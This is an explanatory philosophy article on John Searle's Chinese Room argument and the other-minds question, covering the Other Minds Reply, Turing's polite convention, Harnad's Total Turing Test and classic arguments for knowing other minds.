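# Attributing understanding to people and machines: the other-minds question in the Chinese Room dispute

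## What is the Chinese Room argument, and where does the attribution of understanding come into it?

The Chinese Room argument is an argument in the philosophy of mind that running a computer program, however good, is not enough to make anything understand a language. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, a 1980 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. The journal printed the article with comments from 27 researchers and Searle's replies. There is still no consensus on whether the argument is sound, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument*.

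Most of the dispute is about computers, but part of it is about how we credit other people with understanding, which we do all the time without looking inside their heads. Philosophers use "attribution" (or "imputation") to mean crediting a person, an animal or a machine with a mental state. One early reply to Searle, the Other Minds Reply, is that we judge people by their behaviour and must in principle judge computers the same way.

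### Schank's story program

Searle aimed his article at the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale University, who in the 1970s wrote programs that took in short stories and answered questions about them, including questions whose answers the stories never stated. In one of Searle's illustrations, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Anyone who knows restaurants will say that he didn't eat the hamburger. In a second version, the man is very pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, so the answer is that he did eat it. Schank's program could give such answers because Schank's group had supplied it with a "script", a store of information about what usually happens in restaurants.

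Searle and his opponents agreed that the program gave sensible answers. Searle rejected the further claims by enthusiasts that the machine literally understood the story and that the program explained how people understand stories. He called the position behind these claims "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind, useful for stating and testing hypotheses precisely. He added in a note that he was not saying Schank himself held the strong view. He also thought the details of Schank's programs did not matter, since he meant the same objection to apply to any computer simulation of human mental life.

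### The room

Searle proposed testing a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if your own mind worked the way the theory says all minds work. So he imagined himself in the computer's place.

Searle imagines himself in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and is not even sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those of the first. A third batch comes with more English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. The rules are "formal", meaning that he can apply them just by looking at the shapes of the symbols. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.

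The idea that a person could do a computer's work by hand predates the Chinese Room argument. In 1948 the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote about a "paper machine" for chess, a set of instructions in ordinary language for a person to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this person need not know how to play chess or even that a game is going on.

In a part of Searle's scenario that summaries often omit, the people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. Over time the programmers get so good at writing rules, and he gets so good at following them, that nobody reading his Chinese answers could tell them from a native speaker's. Judged from outside, his answers in the two languages are equally good, but he understands all of the English and none of the Chinese. The comparison matters because he knows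 from answering in English what understanding is like, so he doesn't have to guess what is missing when he answers in Chinese.

### The argument in steps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out what it calls the narrow argument as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that assumes a view and derives something false from it. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for conversing in Chinese such that anything that runs the program thereby comes to understand Chinese.
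2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The first step covers anything that runs the program, so a single exception would refute it, and the man in the room is supposed to be that exception. The word "thereby" matters because he could learn Chinese by taking lessons; the claim is that following the program does not teach it to him. The first step can be read as a claim about what could exist, so nobody has to have written such a program. All the evidence for the second step comes from the thought experiment. Critics can accept that the man does not understand Chinese and still resist the conclusion. Supporters of the Systems Reply, for example, say that he is only one part of a larger system, and that the system understands.

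Searle's conclusion was narrower than many summaries suggest. He thought machines could think, since brains are machines and they think. His objection applied to any program, not just Schank's, because a person could follow whatever formal rules a programmer added and still gain no understanding. He was more guarded about strong AI's second claim, that programs explain human understanding. He took the example to suggest that the program has nothing to do with his own understanding of English, but admitted that it does not demonstrate this.

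In a 1984 book, Searle gave a more general version of the argument, based on the difference between syntax (the form of symbols and the rules for handling them by form) and semantics (what the symbols mean). It has three premises: programs are purely syntactic, human minds have semantic contents, and syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it. Searle concluded that programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them. The room is meant to support the third premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Chinese Room Argument* records that by 1990 he was calling the premises "axioms" and had added a fourth, that brains cause minds.

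### Intentionality, behaviourism and functionalism

Searle often states his conclusion in terms of intentionality, the property of being about something. This technical term has little to do with doing things on purpose. The belief that the hamburger was burned is about a hamburger, but a vague anxiety with no object is not about anything, so Searle does not count it as an intentional state. Sentences are about things too, but on his view only because somebody interprets them. The Chinese symbols that pass through the room are about restaurants for the people outside, who can read them, but about nothing for the man inside. When Searle denies that a computer understands a story, he means that its symbols have meaning only for the programmers and the readers.

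Two theories of mind are background to the argument. One is behaviourism, which here means the view that to understand is to behave, or be disposed to behave, in certain ways. On this view, understanding Chinese is nothing more than responding to Chinese as people who understand it do.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the kind of state it is: what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other inner states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a doorstop, which can be made of wood or rubber because what it does makes it a doorstop. A functionalist about pain might hold that pain is, among other things, a state that bodily damage typically causes and that the sufferer wants to be rid of, and a creature without human nerves could be in such a state. Unlike behaviourists, functionalists think that two systems could give the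 same replies and still differ in understanding, if different inner processes produced those replies. Strong AI is close to the form of functionalism that takes the relevant causal roles to be roles in a computation.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the room is meant as a counterexample to both behaviourism and functionalism. The man behaves as if he understood Chinese but does not, which counts against behaviourism. He could also be running any program and still not understand Chinese, which counts against functionalism. The objection to functionalism is harder to defend. Georges Rey, a philosopher who defends functionalism, argued in 1986 that an isolated room which only exchanges symbols is not functionally equivalent to a Chinese speaker who sees, hears and acts in the world. If he is right, a functionalist can agree that there is no understanding in the room without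 giving up any part of the theory.

### Is "understanding" too vague a word?

Some of Searle's critics objected to the word "understanding." They said that understanding comes in different degrees, kinds and levels. In their view, there is often no plain yes or no answer to whether someone understands something, and the answer may be more a matter of decision than of fact.

Searle agreed with all of this but thought it beside the point. His argument needs only clear cases, some where "understanding" literally applies and some where it does not. He understands stories in English, to a lesser degree stories in French, to a still lesser degree stories in German, and stories in Chinese not at all. His car and his adding machine understand nothing. He thought we speak metaphorically when we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open or that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature,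 and that we do so naturally because tools are extensions of our purposes. If Schank's computer understood stories only in the way that the door understands its instructions, there would be nothing worth discussing. But Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, had written in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same kind as human cognition, and Searle set out to refute that claim. He concluded that the computer's understanding is "zero", rather than partial like his understanding of German.

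This answers the complaint about vagueness, since a vague word can still have clear applications. But it does not tell us whether a computer that answers as well as a native speaker understands, and few people who think that such a computer does will be persuaded by a comparison with a car. Searle needs the Chinese Room thought experiment to argue that the computer does not understand.

Searle also needs his opponents to use "understand" in its ordinary sense, and Schank sometimes did not. In 1978 Schank explained that by "understand" he meant that his program SAM could build a linked causal chain of representations of what took place in a story. A program might well do that, and the Chinese Room does not show otherwise. The argument concerns the everyday competence of a reader who knows what a hamburger is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by 2015 Schank himself was saying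 that no computer can understand what you tell it.

### The people outside

The people who read the answers attribute understanding to somebody in the room because the Chinese is fluent and sensible. According to Searle, they are wrong to do so.

If Searle is right, the readers' attribution of understanding is reasonable but false. The answers really are as good as a native speaker's, and the readers have nothing else to go on. Unlike us, they don't know how the man produces the answers, or that he says he understands none of them. Elsewhere in the article, Searle says we would likewise find it rational to attribute intentionality to a robot that behaved just like a human being, as long as we knew nothing more about it.

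The readers are in much the same position as the judge in the Turing test. Turing proposed in 1950 that if a computer can pass for a human in a typed conversation, we should count it as intelligent. The man in the room passes such a test for Chinese, and Searle takes this to show that the test is inadequate.

They are also in much the same position as we are with each other, and the Other Minds Reply is based on this similarity. Searle answered briefly that the problem is not how he knows that other people have cognitive states, but "what it is that I am attributing to them" when he says that they do.

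### Three questions about a pupil and her fractions

That answer separates questions that are easily confused, as a classroom example shows. A teacher wants to know whether a pupil understands fractions. The pupil adds 1/2 and 1/3, writes 5/6, and gets nine more sums right.

The evidential question is what justifies the teacher in believing that the pupil understands. Ten right answers are some evidence, but they count for much less if the teacher finds an answer sheet in the pupil's desk, and for more if the pupil can explain why a third is bigger than a quarter. A possibility between copying and understanding is that the pupil has memorised a recipe (cross-multiply and add for the top number, multiply the two bottom numbers for the bottom one), which gives 5/6 every time, even to someone who has no idea that a fraction is a quantity.

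When the teacher writes "understands fractions" on the report card, she presumably means more than that the pupil got ten sums right, since she could have written that instead. She may mean that the pupil will cope with unfamiliar problems, or that the pupil grasps what a third is. These are different claims, and two teachers can use the same phrase for them without noticing.

The constitutive question is what understanding fractions consists in, regardless of the evidence anyone has for it. A behaviourist will say it consists in being disposed to handle fractions correctly across a wide enough range of situations. A functionalist will say it consists in having inner states with the right causes and effects. Searle holds that the pupil must have states that are about quantities, and that her brain must produce them. The teacher can mark the sums without taking a side, and she can know what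 she means by "understands" without a theory of what in the pupil makes the word apply.

Ten right answers may be excellent evidence of understanding without being what understanding is, so answering the evidential question does not settle the constitutive one. Turing, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads him, addressed only the evidential question, claiming that we would be warranted in attributing thought to a machine that passed his test but offering no definition of thought. A behaviourist goes further and says that having the right dispositions is what understanding is. Both would attribute thought to a machine that passed. But if the room really would answer every question as a Chinese speaker does, the behaviourist has to say that there is understanding in the room, because on that view such answers are all that understanding Chinese requires. Someone who shares only Turing's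 view of the evidence can change her mind after seeing that the room contains a man following rules.

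## If behaviour is enough for people, must it be enough for machines?

The Other Minds Reply holds that if we credit people with understanding because of what they say and do, then consistency requires us to credit a machine that says and does the same. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes had already proposed using behaviour to decide who has a mind, and he expected every machine to fail the test.

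### Descartes on speech

In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes gave two ways to tell a real human being from a machine that looked like one. The first was by its speech. He allowed that a machine might utter words, and even ask what you want when you touch it in one place and cry out that you are hurting it when you touch it in another. But he thought that no machine could arrange its words in different ways to answer the sense of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest people can. The second was by the range of things it could do. He thought a machine might do some things better than we do but would fail at others, because it would need a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action, while reason serves us in every situation.

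Descartes applied the speech test to animals too. He argued that magpies and parrots can produce words without expressing thoughts, while people born deaf and mute invent signs to make themselves understood. He concluded that animals have no reason at all. In 1649 he wrote to the English philosopher Henry More that speech is the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body.

For Descartes, speech was only a sign of thought, which took place in an immaterial soul. He therefore answered the evidential question by appeal to behaviour and the constitutive one by appeal to the soul. He could rely on speech as a sign because he expected no machine to speak sensibly. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by 2022 language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to continue text) could write college-level essays and pass exams that screen applicants to graduate schools.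 Anyone who still treats sensible speech as a certain sign of thought has to credit such programs with thought or explain why the sign fails in their case.

### Turing's polite convention

Turing used the comparison with people to defend machines. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 article that proposed his test, he replied to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or composed a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had done so.

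Turing took Jefferson's objection, in its most extreme form, to mean that the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man. This is solipsism, the view that one can be sure of no mind but one's own. Turing admitted that it may be the most logical view, but said that it makes communicating ideas hard, since A will believe that A thinks and B does not, while B believes the reverse. Instead of arguing for ever, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expected most supporters of the objection to abandon it rather than become solipsists.

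Turing also imagined an examiner questioning a machine about a sonnet it had written. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing pointed out that examiners use oral questioning like this to find out whether a student really understands something or has learnt it parrot fashion.

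The two passages support different arguments. If we credit each other with thought only out of politeness, we could extend the courtesy to machines or refuse it without being mistaken about them. The examiner, however, uses the answers to find out whether the speaker understands. The Other Minds Reply likewise needs good answers to be a reason to believe that the speaker understands.

### The argument in premises

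Searle heard the Other Minds Reply at Yale, as a claim about what computers could do in principle. Set out in premises, the consistency argument is:

1. We credit other people with understanding on the basis of their behaviour alone.
2. A machine could behave as well as people do.
3. Like evidence requires like attribution.
4. So we must credit such a machine with understanding.

The argument applies even if nobody has built the machine, because it concerns what we would have to say if somebody did. We could also be consistent with its premises by no longer attributing understanding to people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of the reply is that if the room's behaviour does not make it reasonable to attribute understanding, then similar behaviour does not make it reasonable in the case of human beings either. Almost nobody will accept that, so in practice the argument gives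 people a reason to attribute understanding to the machine. Turing pressed Jefferson in the same way.

A critic can question any of the premises. We may have evidence about other people besides their behaviour, such as the fact that their bodies and brains are like ours. "As well as people do" might refer to a typed conversation or to a whole life. Two identical answers may not be the same kind of evidence if we know they were produced in very different ways.

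### What the argument needs in order to refute Searle

If all the premises are true, then we must say, given our evidence, that the machine understands. Searle can accept that and still deny that running a program is enough for understanding, just as he holds that the people outside the room are reasonable but wrong to think the person inside understands Chinese.

A comparison with a trial may help. Two defendants face exactly the same evidence, and it is strong. A jury that convicts one of them must in fairness convict the other, but this does not guarantee that both committed the crime. To get from what the jury must decide to what actually happened, we need something more than fairness. The consistency argument likewise needs another premise before it can reach a conclusion about the machine itself:

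5. Anything that we must credit with understanding does understand.
6. So the machine understands.

The first three premises do not support the fifth. A behaviourist can defend it, because on that view the behaviour we observe is a sample of what understanding consists in. But a behaviourist who has established that view can infer the machine's understanding directly from its behaviour, without comparing it with people. The comparison is useful only to someone who has not yet accepted behaviourism, and that person still has no reason to accept the fifth premise.

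Even the sixth step would not quite contradict Searle. He agrees that human beings think and that we could be described as running any number of programs, but he denies that anything thinks solely because it runs the right program. His opponent therefore has to show that the machine's understanding comes from its program and not from some other feature. Searle's short answer to the reply is that the problem is what we attribute to people. This answer challenges the last two steps but not the first four.

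The argument can still help Searle's opponents without the extra steps. If a machine behaves in the ways we accept as evidence of understanding in people, anyone who refuses to attribute understanding to it needs to give a reason. Searle's reason is that we know how the machine produces its answers. Several commentators in 1980 disputed whether that is a good reason.

### The commentators of 1980

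Howard Rachlin, a behaviourist psychologist at Stony Brook, made the clearest argument from the way we judge people. He started from a concession in Searle's answer to the Combination Reply, which imagines a robot that behaves just like a person and has a computer in its head simulating every synapse of a human brain. Searle agreed that we would credit such a robot with understanding as long as we knew nothing more about it, though he thought the simulated synapses would make no difference to our judgement. But if we learned that a man inside was matching meaningless symbols according to rules, Searle said, we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

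Rachlin agreed that we would credit the robot with understanding, but he didn't think that looking inside it should change our minds. He expected the robot to answer questions about a story, laugh and cry in the right places, be able to tell when the story is over, and perhaps behave differently afterwards if the story has a moral. He held that no finite number of tests could make us absolutely certain that it had understood, but that only its later behaviour could show that it had not. Opening it up would make no difference, even if we found a dog, a piece of stale cheese or a man translating Chinese. Rachlin also applied Searle's standard to people. If explaining the robot's behaviour is a reason to stop crediting it with thought, then we might as well stop crediting human beings with thought if scientists discover all the functional properties of the human brain.

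Searle can answer this last point because he objects to a particular kind of explanation. He thinks an account of a brain would explain how it produces mental states, whereas an account of a program would show that the behaviour doesn't need them. Rachlin disagreed with him more fundamentally, holding that the pattern of behaviour is the mental state. That view supports the fifth premise, but it has a consequence that is hard to accept. Rachlin imagined surgeons removing a normal adult's brain and connecting it to tape recorders and teletypewriters, and said it would be ridiculous to claim that this machine could think, since it could not behave like a human being. Many people would worry that it was still thinking. Rachlin also rejected strong AI, and agreed with Searle that the mind can never be a computer program.

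The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued for treating people and machines equally without relying on behaviourism. If engineers ever built a full robot, he saw no reason to doubt that we would be as justified in ascribing intentionality to it as to people. We cannot say precisely what entitles us to claim that people's words refer to things. In practice we use inference to the best explanation, accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for what we observe, and we might one day be justified in doing the same for a machine. He thought arguments against the intentionality of computers typically rely on our ignorance of what justifies us in the human case. His argument does not reduce understanding to behaviour, and it allows other evidence if a good explanation needs it. It also leaves open whether understanding would be the best explanation of what a given machine does.

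Robert Abelson, a psychologist who worked with Schank at Yale, compared the computer with a child learning arithmetic. He asked what a child who learns to add does except apply rules. As the child picks up more rules and connects them with rules about other things, such as coins, we say the child's understanding has grown. Abelson was appealing to how we judge people, but his comparison covers how the child gets the answers as well as the answers themselves, so the machine must resemble the child in more than behaviour.

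Other commentators attacked Searle's reasons for attributing intentionality to animals. He had said that we find this natural with apes, monkeys and dogs because, roughly, we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and we can see that they are made of similar stuff to ourselves, with eyes, noses and skin. John Marshall replied that a chimpanzee's resemblance to us is weak evidence for such a large conclusion, which should take intricate reasoning and subtle experiments to justify. He pointed out that Marin Mersenne, a friend of Descartes, had looked at animals and concluded that they respond to sounds as the wheels of a clock respond to its weight. Pylyshyn called intuitions based on what a creature is made of "anthropocentric chauvinism". These criticisms weaken one reason for treating animals and machines differently, but they do not show that behaviour alone justifies attributing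 intentionality to either.

The philosopher Richard Rorty, one of the best-known commentators, compared Searle to a traditional Catholic defending transubstantiation, who insists that the difference between the sacrament and ordinary bread must lie in the thing itself, not in its place in people's lives. Rorty objected to the idea of an intrinsic difference between the mental and the nonmental. He did not argue from consistency, and his objection would still apply if no machine had ever behaved like a person.

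John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, judged ascriptions of belief by their usefulness. Searle had quoted his remark that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and had objected that a theory on which most machines have beliefs cannot explain what distinguishes minds from everything else. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, a draft of his reply, McCarthy (1980) denied that he meant all machines. He held that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only when that is the best way to express what somebody knows about it, and that the beliefs must also satisfy certain axioms. Thermostats sometimes meet these conditions. For example, a child who is told that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace, will know what to expect. McCarthy compared such simple cases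 to 0 and 1, which belong in the number system even though nobody would need numbers if those were the only ones.

The consistency argument relies on machines behaving like people. A thermostat does not, so McCarthy must have used a different standard to credit it with a belief. He was also more cautious about understanding than about belief, and did not claim that good answers in Chinese were enough for understanding. Searle imagines memorising the whole program and working through it in his head. McCarthy called the man in this case Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out Dr. Jekyll. He agreed that Hyde would not understand Chinese, but said that Jekyll would, provided that certain other conditions for understanding were met.

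### Moravec and the visitor from space

The roboticist Hans Moravec later defended a version of the Other Minds Reply that goes further than the one Searle heard at Yale. He held that attributing intentionality to machines makes sense for the same reasons as attributing it to people. We attribute to other people the ability to attribute mental states, and we also attribute such states to ourselves. Moravec thought that this self-representation is central to consciousness. It does not seem to depend on any particular material, so aliens and suitably programmed computers could be capable of it too.

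Moravec therefore had an account of what a conscious mind is, as well as demanding that people and machines be treated equally. That account could help show that a machine we credit with understanding really does understand. But a critic who doubts that representing oneself in this way is enough for consciousness will not change her mind on hearing that we attribute consciousness to people.

The argument's most persuasive example is a visitor from another planet who talks to us in fluent English. We know nothing about its insides and it shares no ancestors with us, yet after an afternoon of conversation most of us would say that it understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics use such a case against Searle. They argue that if we have the same evidence of understanding for people, the alien and a robot, then what we presuppose about our own species is irrelevant,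 because presuppositions are sometimes false. If we presuppose that people have minds because doing so helps us predict and deal with them, the same could be true of computers.

The alien example is a good objection to the view that only creatures like us can understand, but Searle doesn't hold that view. He wrote that Martians might have intentionality although their brains were made of different stuff, and that this was an empirical question. He disagrees with his critics about cases where we know how a thing works. We don't know how the alien works, and he has already said that we would attribute intentionality to a humanlike robot in that situation. The example becomes a problem for him only if somebody opens up the alien and finds a mechanism that only matches symbols by their shapes. Some people would still say that the alien understands and others would feel that they had been fooled,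 much as people already disagree about the room.

### Harnad's Total Turing Test

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991) argued that typed conversation is not enough to show that a machine behaves as well as a person. He accepted Searle's argument against the original Turing test, which he likened to judging a pen-pal. But he also believed that we have no right to deny a mind to a robot that can do everything we can do.

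Harnad proposed a Total Turing Test. To pass it, a candidate must be able to do everything that real people can do in the world of objects and people, in a way that people cannot tell apart from the way real people do it. This includes recognising, handling and describing actual things as well as conversing. The candidate does not have to look human or be an Einstein, a requirement most of us would fail. Harnad also considered a stricter test in which even the neurons and molecules would have to match. He guessed that it would be unnecessary, because anyone who knew how to build a robot that passed the Total Turing Test would already have solved the main problems of modelling the mind.

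Harnad had several reasons for including the body in the test. People can do much more than type, so a test of typing covers only part of the evidence we use to attribute understanding to them. He also doubted that a machine could converse sensibly about the world indefinitely without having encountered anything in it. Someone who tried to learn a language from a dictionary written only in that language would go from one meaningless string of symbols to another, so Harnad thought that some words must get their meaning from experience. He added that many species can act in the world without language, while he knew of none that had language without being able to act. That is suggestive, but it concerns how language evolved in animals and does not show what a machine could do.

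The larger test is also supposed to escape the Chinese Room. Searle's method is to do everything that the computer does and report that he still does not understand. Harnad considered a robot that behaves as if it sees, which must have sensors that turn light into some other form of energy or into symbols. If Searle receives only the sensors' output, he is not doing everything that the robot does, so his failure to see is not evidence about whether the whole robot sees. If he does the sensors' job by looking at the objects himself, then he does see. In either case, he cannot do everything that the robot does and report that he does not see.

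Searle had considered a similar robot, in which symbols from a television camera reach a man who has no idea where they come from, and he concluded that the robot has no intentional states. Harnad objects that the man is then only part of the robot. This weakens Searle's case by removing one argument that the robot doesn't see, but it does not show that the robot sees.

Harnad then used the consistency argument. The only reason we can give for believing that other people have minds, he argued, is that we cannot tell them apart from someone with a mind like our own. The Total Turing Test is a more systematic version of what we already do with each other, and Harnad held that there is no stronger test short of being the candidate. If behaviour is our only basis for judging other people, he concluded, there is "no ground for withholding the same benefit of the doubt from robots".

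Harnad spoke of the benefit of the doubt because he thought that behaviour gives us no evidence of a mind. In his view, I have no evidence that anyone else has a mind, not even evidence that would make it probable. He contrasted minds with quarks, which physicists cannot observe but believe in because a theory without them fails to predict what happens. But a theory that explained everything a body does would work equally well whether or not there was any experience in that body, so only the candidate could know whether it had a mind.

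The philosopher Larry Hauser objected in 1993 that this conflicts with Harnad's proposal for a larger test. If no behavioural test makes it even probable that something thinks, then adding movement to a test of speech cannot strengthen the case that it does. Hauser also found Harnad's other reasons for the larger test unconvincing.

Harnad has a partial answer. He compared a model that can do only a few human things to a law of motion that holds for only some objects. There are endlessly many such laws, and most are wrong. The more a model has to account for, the fewer rival models are left, which is a good reason for scientists to aim at the whole range of human abilities. But Harnad also said that the larger test gives us the best chance of finding the physical conditions for having a mind, and his own view undercuts this claim. If passing the test is no evidence of a mind, then narrowing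 down the models only brings us closer to an explanation of what bodies do, which is all he elsewhere says Turing testing can provide.

Hauser agreed with Harnad that the scepticism follows if private conscious experience is what separates real thought from as-if thought. But he thought we should give up the reliance on private experience, which he also saw behind Harnad's support for the Chinese Room, rather than give up all claim to know that other people think. He held that passing Turing's test is strong evidence of thought. This view suits the consistency argument better than Harnad's scepticism does, because "like evidence requires like attribution" can support a belief about a machine only if there is some evidence to begin with. It also makes the argument less conclusive, since even strong evidence can mislead, and what we learn about how a machine works might outweigh it.

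## On what basis do we credit other people with understanding?

The consistency argument begins with the claim that we credit other people with understanding on the basis of their behaviour alone. Philosophers were debating this before computers existed, as part of the other-minds problem, which concerns what justifies the belief that anyone other than oneself has a mind. I often know without evidence that I am in pain or have understood what somebody said, but I never know in this way that somebody else is in pain or has understood.

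The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* distinguishes a teacher's everyday doubt about whether a pupil has followed the lesson from the philosopher's doubt about whether everyone else might be an automaton that moves and talks as I do but thinks and feels nothing. Proving that pupils have minds would not help the teacher, who never doubted it. We can have both doubts about a machine, asking whether it understands Chinese in particular and whether it is the kind of thing that understands anything.

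Philosophers disagree about how we know other minds, and their accounts have different consequences for machines. None of these accounts has majority support, as Alec Hyslop noted in an earlier version (2005) of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Other Minds*.

### The argument from analogy

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version of the argument from analogy in 1865. He offered two reasons for believing that the walking and speaking figures around him had sensations and thoughts. First, they have bodies like his, and he knew from his own case that having such a body is a condition of having feelings. Second, they act and show outward signs as he does, and he knew from experience that feelings caused these signs in him. Bertrand Russell was still using the argument in the 1920s.

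Behaviour is only part of Mill's evidence for other minds. A computer that conversed as well as a person would meet his second condition, behaving as we do, but not his first, having a body like ours. We could still argue that it probably has a mind because it talks as we do, but we would have less evidence than we have for a neighbour's.

The usual objection is that the argument generalises from one case. Philosophy Talk gives the example of two hundred similar cars on a freeway. If I notice a box of tissues on the front seat of one, I have a very poor reason to think the others all have one too. Mine is the only mind I have been able to compare with a body, so I seem to be in the position of someone who has looked into one car.

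A. J. Ayer replied in 1956 that each of us has observed many connections between mental states and behaviour, although only in ourselves. Hyslop and Frank Jackson answered in 1972 that these observations may show that a lot of human behaviour goes with mental states, but that this could be true even if some people had no mental states at all. They thought one case could still be enough, because a single case can sometimes establish a causal connection. Someone who drops a glass on a stone floor, for example, learns something about other glasses. On this view, the comparison with tissues in a car is a poor one, because nothing about how a car works causes it to contain tissues.

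The fact that my mental states cause my behaviour doesn't prove that similar behaviour in you has a similar cause, because like effects can have different causes. A street may be wet because of rain or a burst pipe. In a 1995 book, Hyslop recommended arguing from the brain instead. My brain states cause my mental states, and like causes have like effects, so similar brain states in you will cause similar mental states. This makes the argument stronger for people, but because it relies on similarity between brains, it gives no reason to attribute a mind to a machine without a brain, however well the machine talks. Nor does it show that the machine has no mind, since something other than a brain might have the same effect.

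In *Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hauser (1993) considered defending Searle by saying that I can infer that other people have minds because they have brains, as I do. Hauser thought that one case, my own, was far too little evidence to justify how sure we are about other people. He added that even if I know I need a brain to think, I don't know that having one is enough. In Searle's example, the man in the room has a human brain and behaves as if he understood Chinese, but supposedly doesn't understand it. This example works only against a crude version of the defence. In a more careful version, we would compare what happens in the man's brain with what happens in a Chinese speaker's, and the two presumably differ a great deal.

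Critics also complain that nobody can check the conclusion that another person has a mind. Even telepathy would not help, since a pain I shared with you would be my own, and I would still have to work out that you had one too. Ayer remarked that telepathy is in this respect "no better than the telephone". Hyslop and Jackson did not think this mattered, because a check could show either that you have a mind or that you don't, so the mere possibility of checking would add nothing to my evidence.

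### Inference to the best explanation

Many philosophers now prefer to argue from the best explanation of people's behaviour rather than from one's own case. Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that we should believe in other minds for the same reason physicists believe in electrons. We can observe neither, but both explain what we do observe better than the alternatives. He rejected as implausible the alternatives that God works other people like puppets, that I am the only person whose behaviour has mental causes, and that other people's mental states are entirely different in nature from mine.

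This argument does not require other minds to belong to creatures like me. Pargetter thought it could support belief in the minds of animals, and of people who behave or feel very differently from most others. In principle, it could also support belief in a machine's mind, and Pylyshyn appealed to the same kind of inference in his reply to Searle.

However, whether an explanation is the best depends on its rivals, and these differ for people and machines. The idea that God controls my neighbour's behaviour is not a serious rival to the idea that she understands. But engineers did build the computer, and an account of its program may explain its answers without mentioning understanding. Some functionalists will say that this account is not a rival, because running such a program is understanding. Whoever is right, the same method of inference can clearly favour understanding in a person and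 leave the question open for a machine that gives identical answers.

Andrew Melnyk objected in 1994 that I cannot learn enough about your mind from your behaviour without drawing on my own experience. From your behaviour alone, I may infer that something inside you makes you wince, but not that it hurts. He therefore combined the two arguments, using my own case to say what mental states are like and choosing between hypotheses by how well they explain your behaviour. He also thought a complete answer to the other-minds problem would probably need more than one approach.

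### Harnad's objection about unobservables

Harnad's contrast between minds and quarks counts against Pargetter's comparison with electrons. If Harnad is right, everything we could observe about other people, including their brains, fits equally well with their having minds and with their having none. He thought the mind could explain anything only if dualism were true and the mind were a second kind of stuff with causal powers of its own. In his view, even natural selection could not favour having a mind, since it can only act on differences in what bodies do.

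Harnad admitted that physicists face a similar worry. A theory might fit everything they will ever observe even if the world works in some other way. He thought this difference could never matter to us, whereas it matters a great deal to a person or robot whether there is any experience behind its behaviour.

Two hypotheses can fit people's behaviour equally well without having equally good support. The hypothesis that God moves everyone like puppets also fits everything people do, yet we reject it without needing an observation that refutes it. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor argued in 1965 that we can be justified in accepting an explanation because the whole system it belongs to is simple and plausible and predicts well. By that standard, the hypothesis that other people have no minds does badly. Other people have brains like mine that developed in much the same way, so I would have to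 suppose that only my brain produces a mind, with nothing to explain the exception.

This reply to Harnad is good when applied to people, but it relies on the similarity between their brains and mine. If a machine had no mind, an obvious difference between us might explain why. The reply therefore can't show that we should give a robot the same credit as a person merely because it behaves the same way.

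Hauser, by contrast, avoided scepticism about other minds by giving up the claim that private experience is what makes thought real. Someone who accepts that claim probably won't be persuaded, but it is fair to ask whether she can be more certain of it than she is that her friends think.

Harnad's objection may not concern understanding at all. In *Harnad responds*, his answer to Searle's criticism, Harnad wrote that there is something it is like to think that the cat is on the mat, and that thoughts get their meaning from this subjective quality. Functionalists deny this. They hold that understanding is an inner state with certain causes and effects, so removing it from a brain would observably change what the person says and does. If they are right, Harnad's objection applies to consciousness but not to understanding. Harnad conceded in the same reply that general scepticism about other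 people's minds is not particularly useful, but he thought that scientists who study animals, brains or machines cannot avoid asking whether what they are studying has a mind.

### Criteria

Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested a different connection between behaviour and the mind. He distinguished symptoms, which we learn from experience to associate with a condition, from criteria, which are part of how we use the word for it. Philosophers often illustrate criteria with itching and scratching. Nobody discovered by research that itches make people want to scratch, and someone who didn't know this would hardly have the concept of an itch.

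Norman Malcolm, who was much influenced by Wittgenstein, thought the argument from analogy went wrong at its first step. It assumes that I learn what pain is by attending to my own, and then asks whether other people have the same thing. But if I learned the word that way, it isn't clear what "the same thing" could mean in somebody else. Wittgenstein compared this to explaining "it is 5 o'clock on the sun" by saying that the sun then has the same time as we do when our clocks show five. One could similarly object that saying a machine has "just what I have when I understand" doesn't help unless we know what would count as its having that.

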